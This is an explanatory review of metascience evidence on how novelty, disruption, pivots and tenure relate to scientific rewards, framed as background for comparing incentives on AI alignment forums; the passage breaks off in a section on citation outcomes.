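# How research incentives reward novelty and incremental extension: the evidence from science, and how far it applies to AI alignment research

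## What counts as novelty, and how is it measured?

Metascience, or the science of science, is the study of research itself. Its economists, sociologists and information scientists mostly use databases that record who published what, who cited whom and who won which grant. Some also run experiments, for example by having reviewers grade research proposals under controlled conditions. They often ask whether careers, citations, grants and journals reward novel work or extensions of existing work. The answer depends on how they identify novel work. Because nobody can read twenty million papers, they usually have a computer score each paper's novelty from its list of references.

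Much of the conceptual work in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, appears on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum ("the forums"). Authors post there without journal review, and readers respond with votes and comments. Some participants say, rightly or not, that the forums reward new frameworks and neglect extensions of old ones. Metascientists have spent years measuring how the established sciences reward novelty and extension. Their results are a natural point of comparison, provided that both groups mean the same thing by "new".

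### Five meanings of the word

Most metascience studies combinatorial novelty, the extent to which a paper or proposal joins pieces of knowledge that earlier work had never or rarely joined. The idea comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought of innovation as new combinations of existing things. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) gives an example from medicine. Valproic acid was a common drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, but nobody knew how it worked. Separate research dealt with histone deacetylase, an enzyme that holds back the activity of genes. In 2001 Peter Klein and his colleagues made a new link between these two existing literatures by showing that the drug blocks the enzyme.

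A pivot is a researcher's move into topics far from their earlier work, such as the physicist Leo Szilard's switch to biology. The topics may already be familiar to others in the field. Disruption is measured by how later authors cite a paper. The paper is disruptive if they cite it but not the work it built on, and consolidating if they cite both.

A claim can also be new simply because nobody has made it before. *New and atypical combinations* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2020) cites the discovery of giant magnetoresistance, which was a fundamental breakthrough even though it came from within one area of physics. The discovery won the 2007 Nobel Prize in Physics and led to smaller hard disks with more storage. Finally, an author can give an old idea a new name or set it in a new framework. The new vocabulary may make the idea easier to use, but the underlying claim is the same.

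Extension develops, tests or corrects an existing claim, method or framework. Replication repeats an earlier study to see whether its result holds. Both can involve novelty, since testing an old claim may require a new combination of methods.

Risk is the chance that a project yields nothing publishable or has very uncertain impact. It is distinct from novelty, though the two terms are often used interchangeably. A conventional clinical trial can fail, while an unusual pairing of two reliable methods may be almost certain to produce a paper. Wang and colleagues measure risk by the spread of citations. In their statistical model, the citations of a class of papers have mean μ and variance μ + αμ², so a larger α means that individual papers' citation counts fall further above or below the average. This measure covers only published research, so it misses projects that failed before producing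 a paper.

### New pairs of journals

Wang and colleagues set out to score the novelty of every 2001 research article in the Web of Science, a large database of journal papers. They used journals to represent areas of knowledge and calculated the score in four steps.

1. List the journals in a paper's references and form every possible pair.
2. Keep the pairs that no earlier paper, back to 1980, had cited together.
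3. For each new pair, find out how far apart the two journals are. Count how often papers of the preceding three years cited each of them alongside every other journal. These counts form the journal's co-citation profile. Then take the cosine between the two profiles, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if the journals have no partner in common.
4. Subtract each cosine from 1 to get the difficulty of the combination, and add up the difficulties.

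As a formula:

novelty = Σ (1 − cos(i, j)), summed over all new pairs of journals i and j

A paper without a new pair scores 0. Their illustration uses five journals, J1 to J5. Each column below is the profile of one journal, for the three that matter here, and each cell gives the number of papers that cite both journals:

| Cited together with | Profile of J1 | Profile of J2 | Profile of J4 |
|---|---|---|---|
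| J1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| J2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| J3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| J4 | 0 | 2 | – |
| J5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

J1 and J2 have never appeared together. Their profiles across J3, J4 and J5 are (3, 0, 5) and (6, 2, 3). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 18 + 0 + 15 = 33. The lengths of the two profiles are √34 ≈ 5.83 and √49 = 7, so the cosine is 33 / (5.83 × 7) ≈ 0.81 and the difficulty is about 0.19. The pair is new but easy, because many papers already connect both journals to J3 and J5.

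J1 and J4 are further apart. Their profiles across J2, J3 and J5 are (0, 3, 5) and (2, 5, 0), which gives a cosine of about 0.48 and a difficulty of about 0.52. If no paper since 1980 had cited J1 and J4 together either, a paper citing J1, J2 and J4 would score 0.19 for J1–J2 plus 0.52 for J1–J4, or 0.71. The pair J2–J4 adds nothing because two papers had already cited those journals together.

To exclude accidental pairs, Wang and colleagues drop the less cited half of all journals and count a new pair only if another paper uses it again within three years. The reuse rule lets later events affect a score that should describe the paper on the day it appeared. It also discards combinations that nobody took up, which are surely part of what "novel" ought to cover. Wang and colleagues did check their main results against other choices.

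The valproic acid paper cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these were new, and the paper's score of 6.89 put it in the top 1% of its field. Of 661,643 articles, 89% had no new pair, and most of the rest had only one. Wang and colleagues therefore reserve "highly novel" for the top 1% in each field and call the other papers with a new pair "moderately novel". The 89% must include extensions, replications, new claims within a narrow specialty and routine work. All of these score zero, so "non-novel" should not be read as "extension".

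The same cosine can be used to measure pivots. A researcher's pivot is again 1 minus the cosine, this time between the journals cited in their new paper and those cited in their earlier papers. If the earlier work cites three journals in the proportions (8, 2, 0) and the new paper cites them in the proportions (0, 2, 8), the cosine is 4/68, or about 0.06, and the pivot is about 0.94. A paper with a pivot this large could still have zero combinatorial novelty.

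### Pairs rarer than chance

First-ever pairs are a strict criterion. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, used a more graded one on 17.9 million papers. They too work with pairs of journals, but they ask how unusual each pair is. For every year they count how often papers cite journals i and j together. They then shuffle the citations at random, while holding fixed how many each paper makes and receives and how these spread over time, and count again. The comparison gives each pair a z-score:

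z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the counts after shuffling

A journal pair with a positive z-score appears more often than expected by chance, and one with a negative z-score appears less often. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper has a distribution of z-scores. The median measures the paper's conventionality, or how common most of its reference combinations are. The 10th percentile, a tenth of the way up from the rarest pair, measures its novelty, with lower values meaning more novel. Uzzi and colleagues count a paper as high in novelty if its 10th percentile is below zero, and as high in conventionality if its median is in the upper half of all papers' medians. A paper can be high in both because the two numbers describe different parts of the distribution.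 In the papers from 1990 to 2000, 6.7% were high in both. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the procedure on almost 38 million papers from another database and found nearly the same shares for the 1990s.

The two approaches classify very different shares of papers as novel. About 41% of papers pass Uzzi and colleagues' threshold for high novelty, whereas 11% have a new pair by Wang and colleagues' method and 1% count as highly novel. Two studies of "novel papers" may therefore cover quite different groups of papers.

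### Disruption

The disruption index, also known as the CD index, needs later citations as well as references. For a given paper one sorts the later literature into three groups: papers that cite it and none of its references (N_i), papers that cite both it and at least one of its references (N_j), and papers that cite its references but not the paper itself (N_k). *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) gives the formula as a ratio:

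D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

Suppose that paper P cites two earlier works, A and B. Over the next five years, five papers cite P but neither A nor B, two cite both P and A, and three cite A or B but not P. Then D = (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. If the counts were one, six and three, D would be −0.5. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) explains that a paper gets the maximum score, +1, if every later paper in the count cites it and none of its references, and the minimum, −1, if every later paper in the count cites both it and at least one of its references.

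Researchers still dispute what the disruption index measures. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that it captures relative innovation, meaning a paper's ability to displace its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. On that reading, a paper that opens a new question has little to displace, and a high score does not show that a paper is original in an absolute sense.

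D can also fall over time for reasons unrelated to P. As reference lists grow longer and papers more numerous, more papers will cite A or B in passing. Adding ten such papers to the example above lowers D from 0.3 to 3/20 = 0.15. Ranking papers only against others of the same year, as *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) does, partly corrects for this. Leibel and Bornmann reviewed the index and its many variants in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023). They found that some variants agree better with other evidence than the original does, and they want more work on validity before anyone uses the scores to evaluate research.

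### Do the scores agree with experts?

Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, tested both kinds of score on 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015, using F1000Prime, a database in which experts recommend biomedical papers and attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". They used a revised atypicality score, which replaces the shuffling with a ratio of observed to expected pairs but keeps the 10th percentile. If the scores measure novelty, papers with high scores should receive more tags for new work and fewer for confirmation. The table shows how the expected number of tags changes when a score rises by one standard deviation.

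| Expert tag | Atypicality score | New-pair score |
|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% |
| Hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% |
| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% |
| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% (not significant) |
| Confirmation | −13.5% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Negative or null results | −19.9% | −4.8% |

The atypicality score changes in the expected direction on every line. The new-pair score mostly does not, and Bornmann and colleagues question its use. However, their summary statistics list a minimum of −152.86 for the new-pair score. The formula cannot produce a negative number, because co-citation counts are never negative, so each difficulty lies between 0 and 1. The computation seems to have departed from the definition, which may partly explain the score's poor results.

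Even the favourable result is modest, since the model for "new finding" has a pseudo-R², a rough gauge of fit, of 0.33%. A score so loosely related to expert opinion can reveal a tendency across many thousands of papers, but it is not a sound basis for judging a single paper. The comparison also lacks ordinary work, because an expert had already recommended every paper in it and 70% of them were tagged "new finding".

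Novelty measures did worse in a test on physics papers. Fontana and colleagues examined 230,854 articles from American Physical Society journals, including 61 that had contributed to a Nobel Prize or appeared on the society's lists of milestones. These 61 had the same average atypicality score as the rest, 0.62. Sixteen (26%) ranked in the top fifth, compared with the 20% expected by chance, and none ranked in the top 1%. On the new-pair score, 44 of the 61 got zero. The papers on giant magnetoresistance did not stand out on either measure.

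Fontana and colleagues also replaced every paper's references with random ones and recalculated the scores. The atypicality scores changed drastically, while the distribution of new-pair scores hardly moved, which they take as a sign that the new-pair score reflects the structure of the citation network more than the content of papers. That inference is a little strong, because most papers score zero with or without the shuffling, which limits how far the distribution can move, and the share with at least one new pair did rise from 12% to 21%. They also object that the atypicality score correlates at 0.89 with a standard index of interdisciplinarity, so it may largely measure how many distant fields a paper draws on. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this worry about their own score. They found that although 96% of their new pairs cross disciplines, fewer than 8% of the pairs that cross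 disciplines are new.

The two tests do not flatly contradict each other, because one used tags on recommended biomedical papers and the other used a short list of major achievements in physics, chosen for importance as much as for newness. Fontana and colleagues also replaced journals with subject codes, so they tested adapted versions of both scores. Atypicality probably picks up a real but weak tendency in biomedicine and misses many breakthroughs elsewhere. Neither test found clear expert support for the new-pair score, so conclusions that rest on it alone, including some well-known ones about how slowly novel papers gain citations, deserve more caution than they usually get.

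### Text and topic networks

Newer measures use a paper's topics instead of its citations. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (Xiang, Welke and colleagues, 2026) uses the subject headings that the US National Institutes of Health assigns to biomedical papers. It treats the headings as points on a map, with distances based on how earlier papers combined them, and defines a paper's novelty as the length of the shortest route through all its points. This can distinguish papers that have the same average distance between pairs of topics. In the paper's illustration, two papers have four topics each and an average distance of 3. One paper's topics lie almost in a line, so the shortest route is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. In the other, every topic is 3 away from every other, so the route is 9.

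To test the measure, they paired 8,902 papers that F1000Prime experts had tagged as new with similar papers without the tag. Performance is usually reported as the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random tagged paper above a random untagged one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The best route-based scores reached about 0.61, while the average and the 90th percentile of the same distances reached about 0.52, only slightly better than chance. A route through more topics also tends to be longer, so part of the gain may come from the number of headings on a paper.

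Xiang and colleagues compared their measure with text-based measures that Arts and colleagues published in 2025, which count the words, phrases, and pairs of either that appear in no earlier paper. On the F1000Prime papers, their measure did slightly better. On 142 matched pairs of Nobel Prize papers and ordinary ones, counting new combinations of phrases did best, with an AUC of 0.67 against at most 0.61. Prize-winning papers often introduce both new concepts and new terms, and a fixed list of subject headings is slow to include either.

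A topic network can also separate kinds of contribution that a single score would combine. In *Triadic Novelty*, Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) used one to give papers on philanthropy and nonprofit organisations separate scores for introducing topics new to the field, linking distant topics, and strengthening weak existing links. The last of these scores is the closest thing in this literature to a measure of extension. However, it captures only early follow-up work, and it does not distinguish work that tested the original claim from work that merely mentioned the same two topics.

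### Old ideas under new names

Two manuscripts with identical reference lists get the same new-pair score, atypicality and conventionality, even if one reports a new finding and the other describes a familiar one in newly coined terms. These measures use only the references, so refining the formula cannot fix this. They are even harder to apply to forum posts, which may not have a reference list.

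More seriously, the disruption index can score a renamed old idea as highly as work that really displaces older knowledge. Suppose an author renames an idea without citing the original, and the new name catches on. Later writers cite the new paper but not its references, so N_i grows, N_j stays small and the index rises towards +1.

Measuring novelty from a paper's text instead of its references does not necessarily solve the problem. A count of new words gives full credit for any newly coined term, and in Ai and colleagues' method a new label may enter the network as a new topic unless someone has merged it with its synonyms. The official subject headings used by Xiang and colleagues offer some protection, because an indexer can file a renamed idea under its old heading, but the same rigidity made their measure weaker on Nobel Prize papers. Iori (2019), in *Novelty as recombination of knowledge*,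 compares the mix of topics that a statistical model finds in each document, and reports that the resulting score is robust to newly coined words. But two texts with the same mix of topics may make the same claim or opposite claims, and someone who knows the older work has to read both to find out which.

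## Do scientific careers reward risk-taking or tradition?

In 1959 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described an "essential tension" in research. Taber (2020), in *Negotiating the essential tension*, explains it as a conflict between the demands on every academic to work within an established tradition and to innovate. Hiring and promotion committees want a steady flow of publications, and the surest way to publish steadily is to extend an existing line of work. A lasting reputation depends more on original work, which fails more often and can leave a scientist without results for years.

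If this account is right, risky strategies should be rare but well rewarded when they succeed. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) tested this prediction on biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*.

### Six million abstracts as a network

Foster and colleagues started from 6,455,756 abstracts published between 1934 and 2008 in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. The library labels each abstract with the chemicals it deals with, and they used the abstracts with at least two labels. They built a network of these chemicals, linking two chemicals the year after both appeared on the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and about 85 million links.

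A later article can then repeat a link already in the network, make a new link between two known chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the network, which Foster and colleagues call a jump. They also used an algorithm to divide the network into clusters of chemicals that often occur together, which roughly match subfields. A link inside a cluster is a consolidation, and a link between two clusters is a bridge. For example, a 2007 article showed that NAPVSIPQ, a small protein fragment, protects nerve cells against the poison kainic acid. Nobody had linked the two before, and both belonged to the same neurobiology cluster, so the link was a new consolidation.

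From 1983 to 2008, repeats made up 85.8% of all links, new links 12.4% and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed, even though the number of untried pairs of chemicals for every known link rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008.

To interpret this, Foster and colleagues imagined a single average scientist who picks links at random from those available, but with a bias towards some kinds. The chance of picking a repeat is

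P(repeat) = ρR / (νN + ρR + J)

where R is the number of existing links, counted as often as they have occurred, N is the number of possible new links and J is the number of possible jumps. The weights ρ and ν stand for the scientist's taste for repeats and for new links. Fitted to the actual history, the model matched the observed shares closely (a correlation of 0.983), and the weight on repeats rose steeply relative to the weight on new links. Foster and colleagues concluded that scientific attention was narrowing.

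That conclusion depends a good deal on what counts as an opportunity. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, so 181,078 chemicals can form about 16.4 billion pairs. The number of experiments scientists can run grows much more slowly. If the share of new links stays constant while N outgrows R, the fitted ratio of ρ to ν has to rise, whatever scientists prefer. Foster and colleagues reply that scientists are missing opportunities even if the vast majority of untried pairs are physically impossible or pointless. They may be right, but a network of co-occurrences cannot show how many of the 16.4 billion pairs are worth an experiment.

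A repeated link is any pair of chemicals that had appeared together in an earlier article, so a paper with a startling new claim about insulin and glucose would count as a repeat. Very few repeats can be true replications, and many do not extend the earlier work on the pair. The 85.8% is also a share of links rather than articles, and most articles contain several links. The 2013 manuscript has six repeated links for every novel one, but the ratio among studies could be quite different. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) nevertheless states that scientists were six times more likely to do "repeat" research than studies that made new links.

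Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans published a version of the manuscript under the same title in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015, relating their results to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of scientific fields. The main figures match the manuscript's. According to PsyPost's *Pressure to publish or perish may discourage innovative research, UCLA study suggests* (2015), the journal version, like the manuscript, covers more than 6.4 million publications from 1934 to 2008 and 137 awards. UChicago Medicine's account of the journal version reports the same six-to-one ratio and stability over 25 years. The detailed citation figures below come from the 2013 manuscript.

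### What a risky project has to beat

Rare strategies earn more citations. Foster and colleagues measured each strategy's surprise as the negative logarithm of its probability in their model, and counted the citations that articles received in their first three years. A strategy one-tenth as probable as another earned 2.26 more citations on average. Surprise accounted for 29% of the variation in mean citations, but the regression had only 100 data points, one average for each of five strategies in each of twenty years. Individual articles vary far more than yearly averages, so an article's strategy would be a much weaker predictor of its own citations.

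Rare strategies also had a larger standard deviation in citations, which Foster and colleagues take as evidence of risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks because groups of papers with a higher average usually have a wider spread too, so Wang and colleagues measured spread relative to the mean.

The bigger risk is that a project never produces a paper at all. To deal with this, Foster and colleagues classified whole articles as projects. A repeat project has only known links, a new project has at least one new link but no new chemical, and a jump project has at least one new chemical. The expected reward of a project is its chance of publication multiplied by the mean citations of published articles of its kind:

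E(S) = p(S) × c(S)

The mean citations from 1983 to 2002 were 8.38 for repeats, 11.00 for new projects and 12.90 for jumps. A scientist who cares only about average citations should be indifferent between a repeat and a new project when the new project is 0.76 times as likely to reach publication as the repeat (8.38 / 11.00). For a jump, the ratio is 0.65 (8.38 / 12.90). The last column of the table applies these ratios to a case in which 80% of repeat projects reach publication.

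| Project | Mean citations | Break-even chance, relative to a repeat | Break-even chance if repeats succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 8.38 | 1 | 80% |
| New | 11.00 | 0.76 | 61% |
| Jump | 12.90 | 0.65 | 52% |

Foster and colleagues suspect that a new project is more than 24% less likely to succeed than a repeat, and a jump more than 35% less likely. If they are right, a scientist who wants citations should stick to repeats. But MEDLINE contains no failed projects, so it cannot be used to measure the actual failure rate of any strategy. The calculation gives only the odds at which riskier projects and repeats would bring the same citations on average, and the view that the real odds are worse is a judgement.

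The judgement may be too pessimistic. One new pair of chemicals is enough for an article to count as a new project, but an article with ten chemical labels has 45 pairs, and one unfamiliar pair among them may be incidental. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their method picks up such false relationships. Some jumps are also routine, since medicinal chemists regularly make new compounds. A scientist whose bold idea fails can often still publish a more ordinary paper from the same experiments. If novel papers take longer to gather citations, a three-year count also understates their reward.

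On the other hand, the calculation compares projects, but a scientist whose contract ends in five years has to think about citations per year. A jump that takes twice as long as a repeat would earn 12.90 citations in the time that two repeats earn 16.76, even if neither kind of project ever failed. Foster and colleagues also assume a scientist who does not mind risk, and anyone who does would want better odds than those in the table. Their conclusion is plausible on balance, but establishing it would take a record that follows projects from the start, including those that fail.

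### Prizes for gamblers

Repeats may be the best way to collect citations, but Foster and colleagues suggest that some scientists take risks in pursuit of something larger than a good citation record. They compiled a list of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, found the winners in MEDLINE and collected what each had written in the 30 years before the award. Both the winners' articles and the most highly cited articles contained a larger share of jumps and new consolidations than articles in general. The pattern also held for the winners of twelve elite awards, including the two Nobel Prizes in the area, the Lasker awards and the Wolf Prizes.

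New links within a cluster stand out here, although a bridge between distant clusters might seem more adventurous. Foster and colleagues suggest that a new link within a cluster attracts the attention of the established community whose articles built it. On this evidence, the largest rewards often go to scientists who do something new where many others are already working.

The prize data can't establish whether taking risks is a good strategy, because they include the scientists who took risks and won but not the many who may have done the same and failed. Winners may also have had better laboratories or better judgement, which would help both with finding new links and with winning prizes. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, are more far-sighted or are luckier.

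### Caution and its causes

A strategy that is sensible for each scientist may still be wasteful for science as a whole. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, using a similar network drawn from millions of biomedical articles over 30 years. They treated science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover the network. They found that researchers mostly explored the neighbourhood of central, important molecules, and concentrated on these molecules even more as fields matured.

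They then tested thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer, and the efficient ones did the opposite, taking more risks as the field matured. In a young field, the connections near well-known molecules are mostly untested and many experiments succeed, so it makes sense to begin there. Once few of those connections remain, the efficient strategies test more distant ones, which are riskier. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery in the model.

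The model measures efficiency by how quickly new links are discovered, so repeated experiments count as largely redundant. But a first result is often wrong, and somebody has to repeat the experiment to find out. Discovering more links is not clearly an improvement if many of them are false. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on unreliable findings, made a related point in *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (Inside Science, 2015). He said that he did not regard innovation as an absolute value, and that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruption.

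James Evans, who co-wrote the paper, told Inside Science that scientists' caution is partly due to the funding system and tenure, the permanent post that a US university grants after a probationary period. A venture capitalist can back ten risky companies and live off the one that succeeds, but a scientist with a grant for a single project can't spread the risk this way. If the project fails, that failure may be all that a tenure committee sees.

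Daniele Fanelli, another Stanford metascientist, called the analysis impressive but pointed out that the study is observational and that it "remains to be established" that policy makes scientists choose conservative experiments. They may have chosen them for good scientific reasons. A well-studied molecule comes with reliable methods, known side effects and a list of open questions, which would attract even a researcher with a guaranteed job for life.

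Other work gives Fanelli's objection some support. *The clinical trials puzzle* (2023) found that drug developers keep returning to target proteins that others have already tested, and try only about 21 new ones a year on average. A single protein has been the target of 175 drugs, 17% of the total. Drug companies don't seek tenure and have little use for citations, so academic careers cannot be the only cause of this sort of behaviour. But companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid failure, so incentives may still contribute to their caution.

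Yeast biologists also stayed close to what they knew. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (2009) compared the growth of knowledge about yeast genes with 1,000 simulations that put the same discoveries in random order. By 1995, researchers had brought 390 genes into the network of interacting proteins, compared with about 655 in the simulations. For the network of interactions between genes, the figures were 454 and 676. But random order is an odd standard for how biologists should choose genes, since understanding a gene may require a cluster of studies around it.

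Scientists may also combine only the findings they have heard of. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) found that scientists combine only a small percentage of known facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries. Discoveries accumulated faster when the facts behind them started out close together in the citation network. Most combinations could also be missing because scientists lacked the resources or interest to pursue them, or because nobody published the negative results. The slow spread of information would produce a conservative literature even if every career incentive favoured boldness.

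More recent evidence loosely connects career success with established topics. *Risky Business* (2026), an article from the physics foundation FQxI, describes a study of 41 million papers in which Evans and colleagues used a language model to identify work produced with AI. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many articles as others and advanced faster in their careers, and the AI tools favoured well-tried fields over new ideas. Their careers may have benefited simply from the extra papers, in which case familiar topics could spread without anyone rewarding scientists for choosing them.

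Together, these studies provide strong evidence that biomedical researchers stay close to familiar research, but much weaker evidence about why. Following individual scientists as they move or as their job security changes can help separate incentives from other explanations.

### How far scientists move

Most physicists do not move far from their early research topics. In *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017) tracked 14,715 physicists who published in American Physical Society journals from 1976 to 2009. The society sorts papers into 67 main topics. They compared the topics of each physicist's first eight papers with those of the last eight, scoring the change as one minus the cosine similarity, so a score of 1 means no topic in common. The number of physicists fell exponentially as the score rose, and very few switched to completely different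 areas.

They then altered the publication records to see what explained the curve. When they replaced the topics of each physicist's papers with randomly drawn ones, most physicists appeared to have changed a great deal, so the real pattern depends on people moving between related subjects. When they kept the topics but shuffled the order of the papers, large changes became rarer than they really were. This is because physicists tend to return to subjects they worked on recently and leave older ones behind, which slowly takes them away from where they began.

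Large moves could be rare simply because nearby topics are easier to reach, so these results don't show that careers punish movement. Jia and colleagues note that scientists need a steady stream of papers to win promotion and grants, but their model includes neither. It represents a scientist as someone walking along a beach, stepping left or right with equal probability and picking up a shell, which stands for a paper, wherever there is one. Some spots have many shells and most have few, and neighbouring stretches of beach share most of their topics. The walkers have no plan and face no career penalty for moving, yet a population of them shows nearly the same distribution of changes as the physicists did.

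The sample also leaves out some of the physicists who made the boldest changes of field. It includes only those with at least sixteen papers in the society's journals, so one who left early for biology, as Szilard did, might not appear. Still, *Explore with caution* (2019), which also studied physicists, reached a similar conclusion. Physicists explore new topics during their careers but stay close to their first, and the area they start in largely shapes the rest of their careers.

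### The pivot penalty

In a 2025 *Nature* article, Hill and colleagues looked at millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. They called this the pivot penalty.

The pivot penalty is better evidence of the value of specialisation than of hostility to novelty. Researchers who pivot can move into a crowded, conventional field, so their work isn't necessarily novel. They usually know less than the people already there, and they have left behind their collaborators and much of their reputation. These disadvantages could reduce the impact of their work even in a community that was keen to reward originality.

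The penalty for pivoting has other possible explanations. An evaluator for The Unjournal (2025), which publishes open evaluations of research, praised the paper's data and wide scope but thought it had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also raised the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure how far researchers pivot. Timing could matter a great deal because someone who enters a new field may write one or two weak papers while learning it and much better ones later. The penalty on the first paper would then be a temporary loss that led to better work. Using journals could distort the measure in either direction. A researcher whose whole specialty has moved to a new journal would appear to pivot without having changed topic, and one who publishes everything in broad journals could change topic completely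 and appear to have barely moved.

Lost reputation cannot be the whole explanation for the penalty for changing fields, because people with no reputation to lose also face it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants to doctoral programmes who wanted to change discipline were at a disadvantage in admissions. A letter of recommendation from someone who had published in the target discipline seemed to remove roughly three quarters of the penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. Lack of training in the new field, or doubts about the applicant's fit, must account for some of the penalty.

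In the same study, pivoters who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation impact. This is some evidence against the view that the committees were merely prejudiced, because a committee that unfairly turned away outsiders would admit only unusually strong ones, and those should have done better than their classmates. But a department that is unwelcoming at admission may also be unwelcoming afterwards, and students may leave for that reason.

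One study seems to contradict this. *Become a better you* (2021) compared individual scientists' early and late papers and found that those who changed direction more were more likely to gain in citations relative to their earlier work. It notes that they may have moved into "hot" fields, where every paper receives more citations, but reports a strong positive correlation in all the cases it considers.

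The studies conflict partly because they compare different things. *Become a better you* measures improvement as the change in average citations divided by the early average. A scientist who goes from 2 citations per paper to 4 has improved by 100%, while one who goes from 20 to 24 has improved by only 20%. Scientists whose early work was rarely cited have more reason to change direction and more room to improve. Many of them will improve by chance alone, because an unusually poor start tends to be followed by results closer to average. The study also excludes scientists whose change of direction ended their careers, because they have no late papers to compare with their early ones. Its results give some hope to scientists who are doing badly where they are, but they are poor evidence that a successful specialist would gain from moving.

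### Before and after tenure

Tenure is closer to a test of the incentives themselves. US professors on the tenure track have a few years to impress their university and must leave if they are denied tenure, but those who get it have a secure job for life. If the need to publish steadily keeps scientists cautious, they should take more risks once they have tenure.

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 researchers in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before the decision to five years after. On average, their publication rate rose steeply and usually peaked in the year before tenure. It then held steady in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, and fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. The trend changed at tenure whether people were 6 or 14 years past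 their doctorate, so age alone does not explain it. Similar graduates who went to Europe or to government laboratories showed no such change in trend.

By Uzzi's measure, the share of their papers that were novel also tended to rise after tenure, and each professor's most novel paper tended to come after it. About two thirds of the professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure and about a third dropped one, but almost nobody abandoned their earlier research entirely. The share of hit papers, those in the top 5% of citations for their subfield and year, fell.

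On a first reading this is just what the essential tension would lead one to expect. Freed from the need to impress a committee, professors take more risks and have fewer successes. Tripodi and colleagues describe their results as consistent with that idea, but they are careful to add that the analysis is correlational and that novelty shows no obvious sharp break at tenure. The second point is important. The striking evidence for an effect of tenure is the sudden change in the number of papers, and the comparisons with other kinds of researchers deal mainly with output as well. The rise in novelty was gradual. It could come from the security of tenure, but professors also gain experience, money and new colleagues over those same ten years. (Regressions that compare each researcher with themselves and adjust for team size and the length of reference lists gave consistent results, which rules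 out some of the alternatives.)

The fall in hits after tenure may simply be regression to the mean. Everyone in the sample had won tenure, which universities give to people who have recently done well, and some of that success is luck. A group selected for recent success will on average do less well afterwards, even if nobody changes their habits. The comparison with researchers outside the tenure track, whose best papers fall at random points in their careers, does not rule this out, because they did not go through this selection at a fixed date.

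The decline also doesn't seem to come mainly from the new topics. Tripodi and colleagues compared the hit rates of papers by the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure. Pre-tenure papers on topics that the professor later continued had the highest rate. After tenure, papers on new topics had a higher hit rate than papers on the continuing ones, and they were also more novel. If risky exploration were the main reason for the fall in hits, the new topics should have done worst. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that the older topics had started to yield diminishing returns.

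The comparison is somewhat biased towards new topics because it includes only professors who managed to publish on one. Its result can still be consistent with the pivot penalty, because these professors continued their earlier lines of research while adding new ones, and many of the new topics may have been close enough to the old for their expertise to carry over. Such professors can drop an exhausted topic without starting again as beginners.

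## Are novel papers cited more, and how long does it take?

Foster and colleagues gave each article three years to collect citations, which may be too short for novel work. In 2004, for example, Denk and Horstmann described a microscope that scans the surface of a block of tissue, shaves off a thin slice and scans the next layer. Electron microscopes and slicing machines already existed, but combining them this way was new. The microscope automatically produced series of images sharp enough to trace even the finest nerve fibres. Wang and colleagues found that the paper was in the top 1% of its field for novelty, but it did not reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

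To find out whether this is typical, Wang and colleagues tracked citations to their 661,643 papers from 2001 over 15 years. They compared the moderately novel papers and the highly novel top 1% with the 89% that made no new combination of journals. All the comparisons adjust for field, the number of references and authors, and whether the authors came from more than one country. The figures here come from the 2017 version of the study, and earlier drafts give different ones.

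### More citations and a wider spread

Highly novel papers received 16% more citations on average than non-novel ones, and moderately novel papers received 3% more. Citation counts were also 18% more dispersed among highly novel papers than among non-novel ones, while moderately novel papers showed no difference in dispersion.

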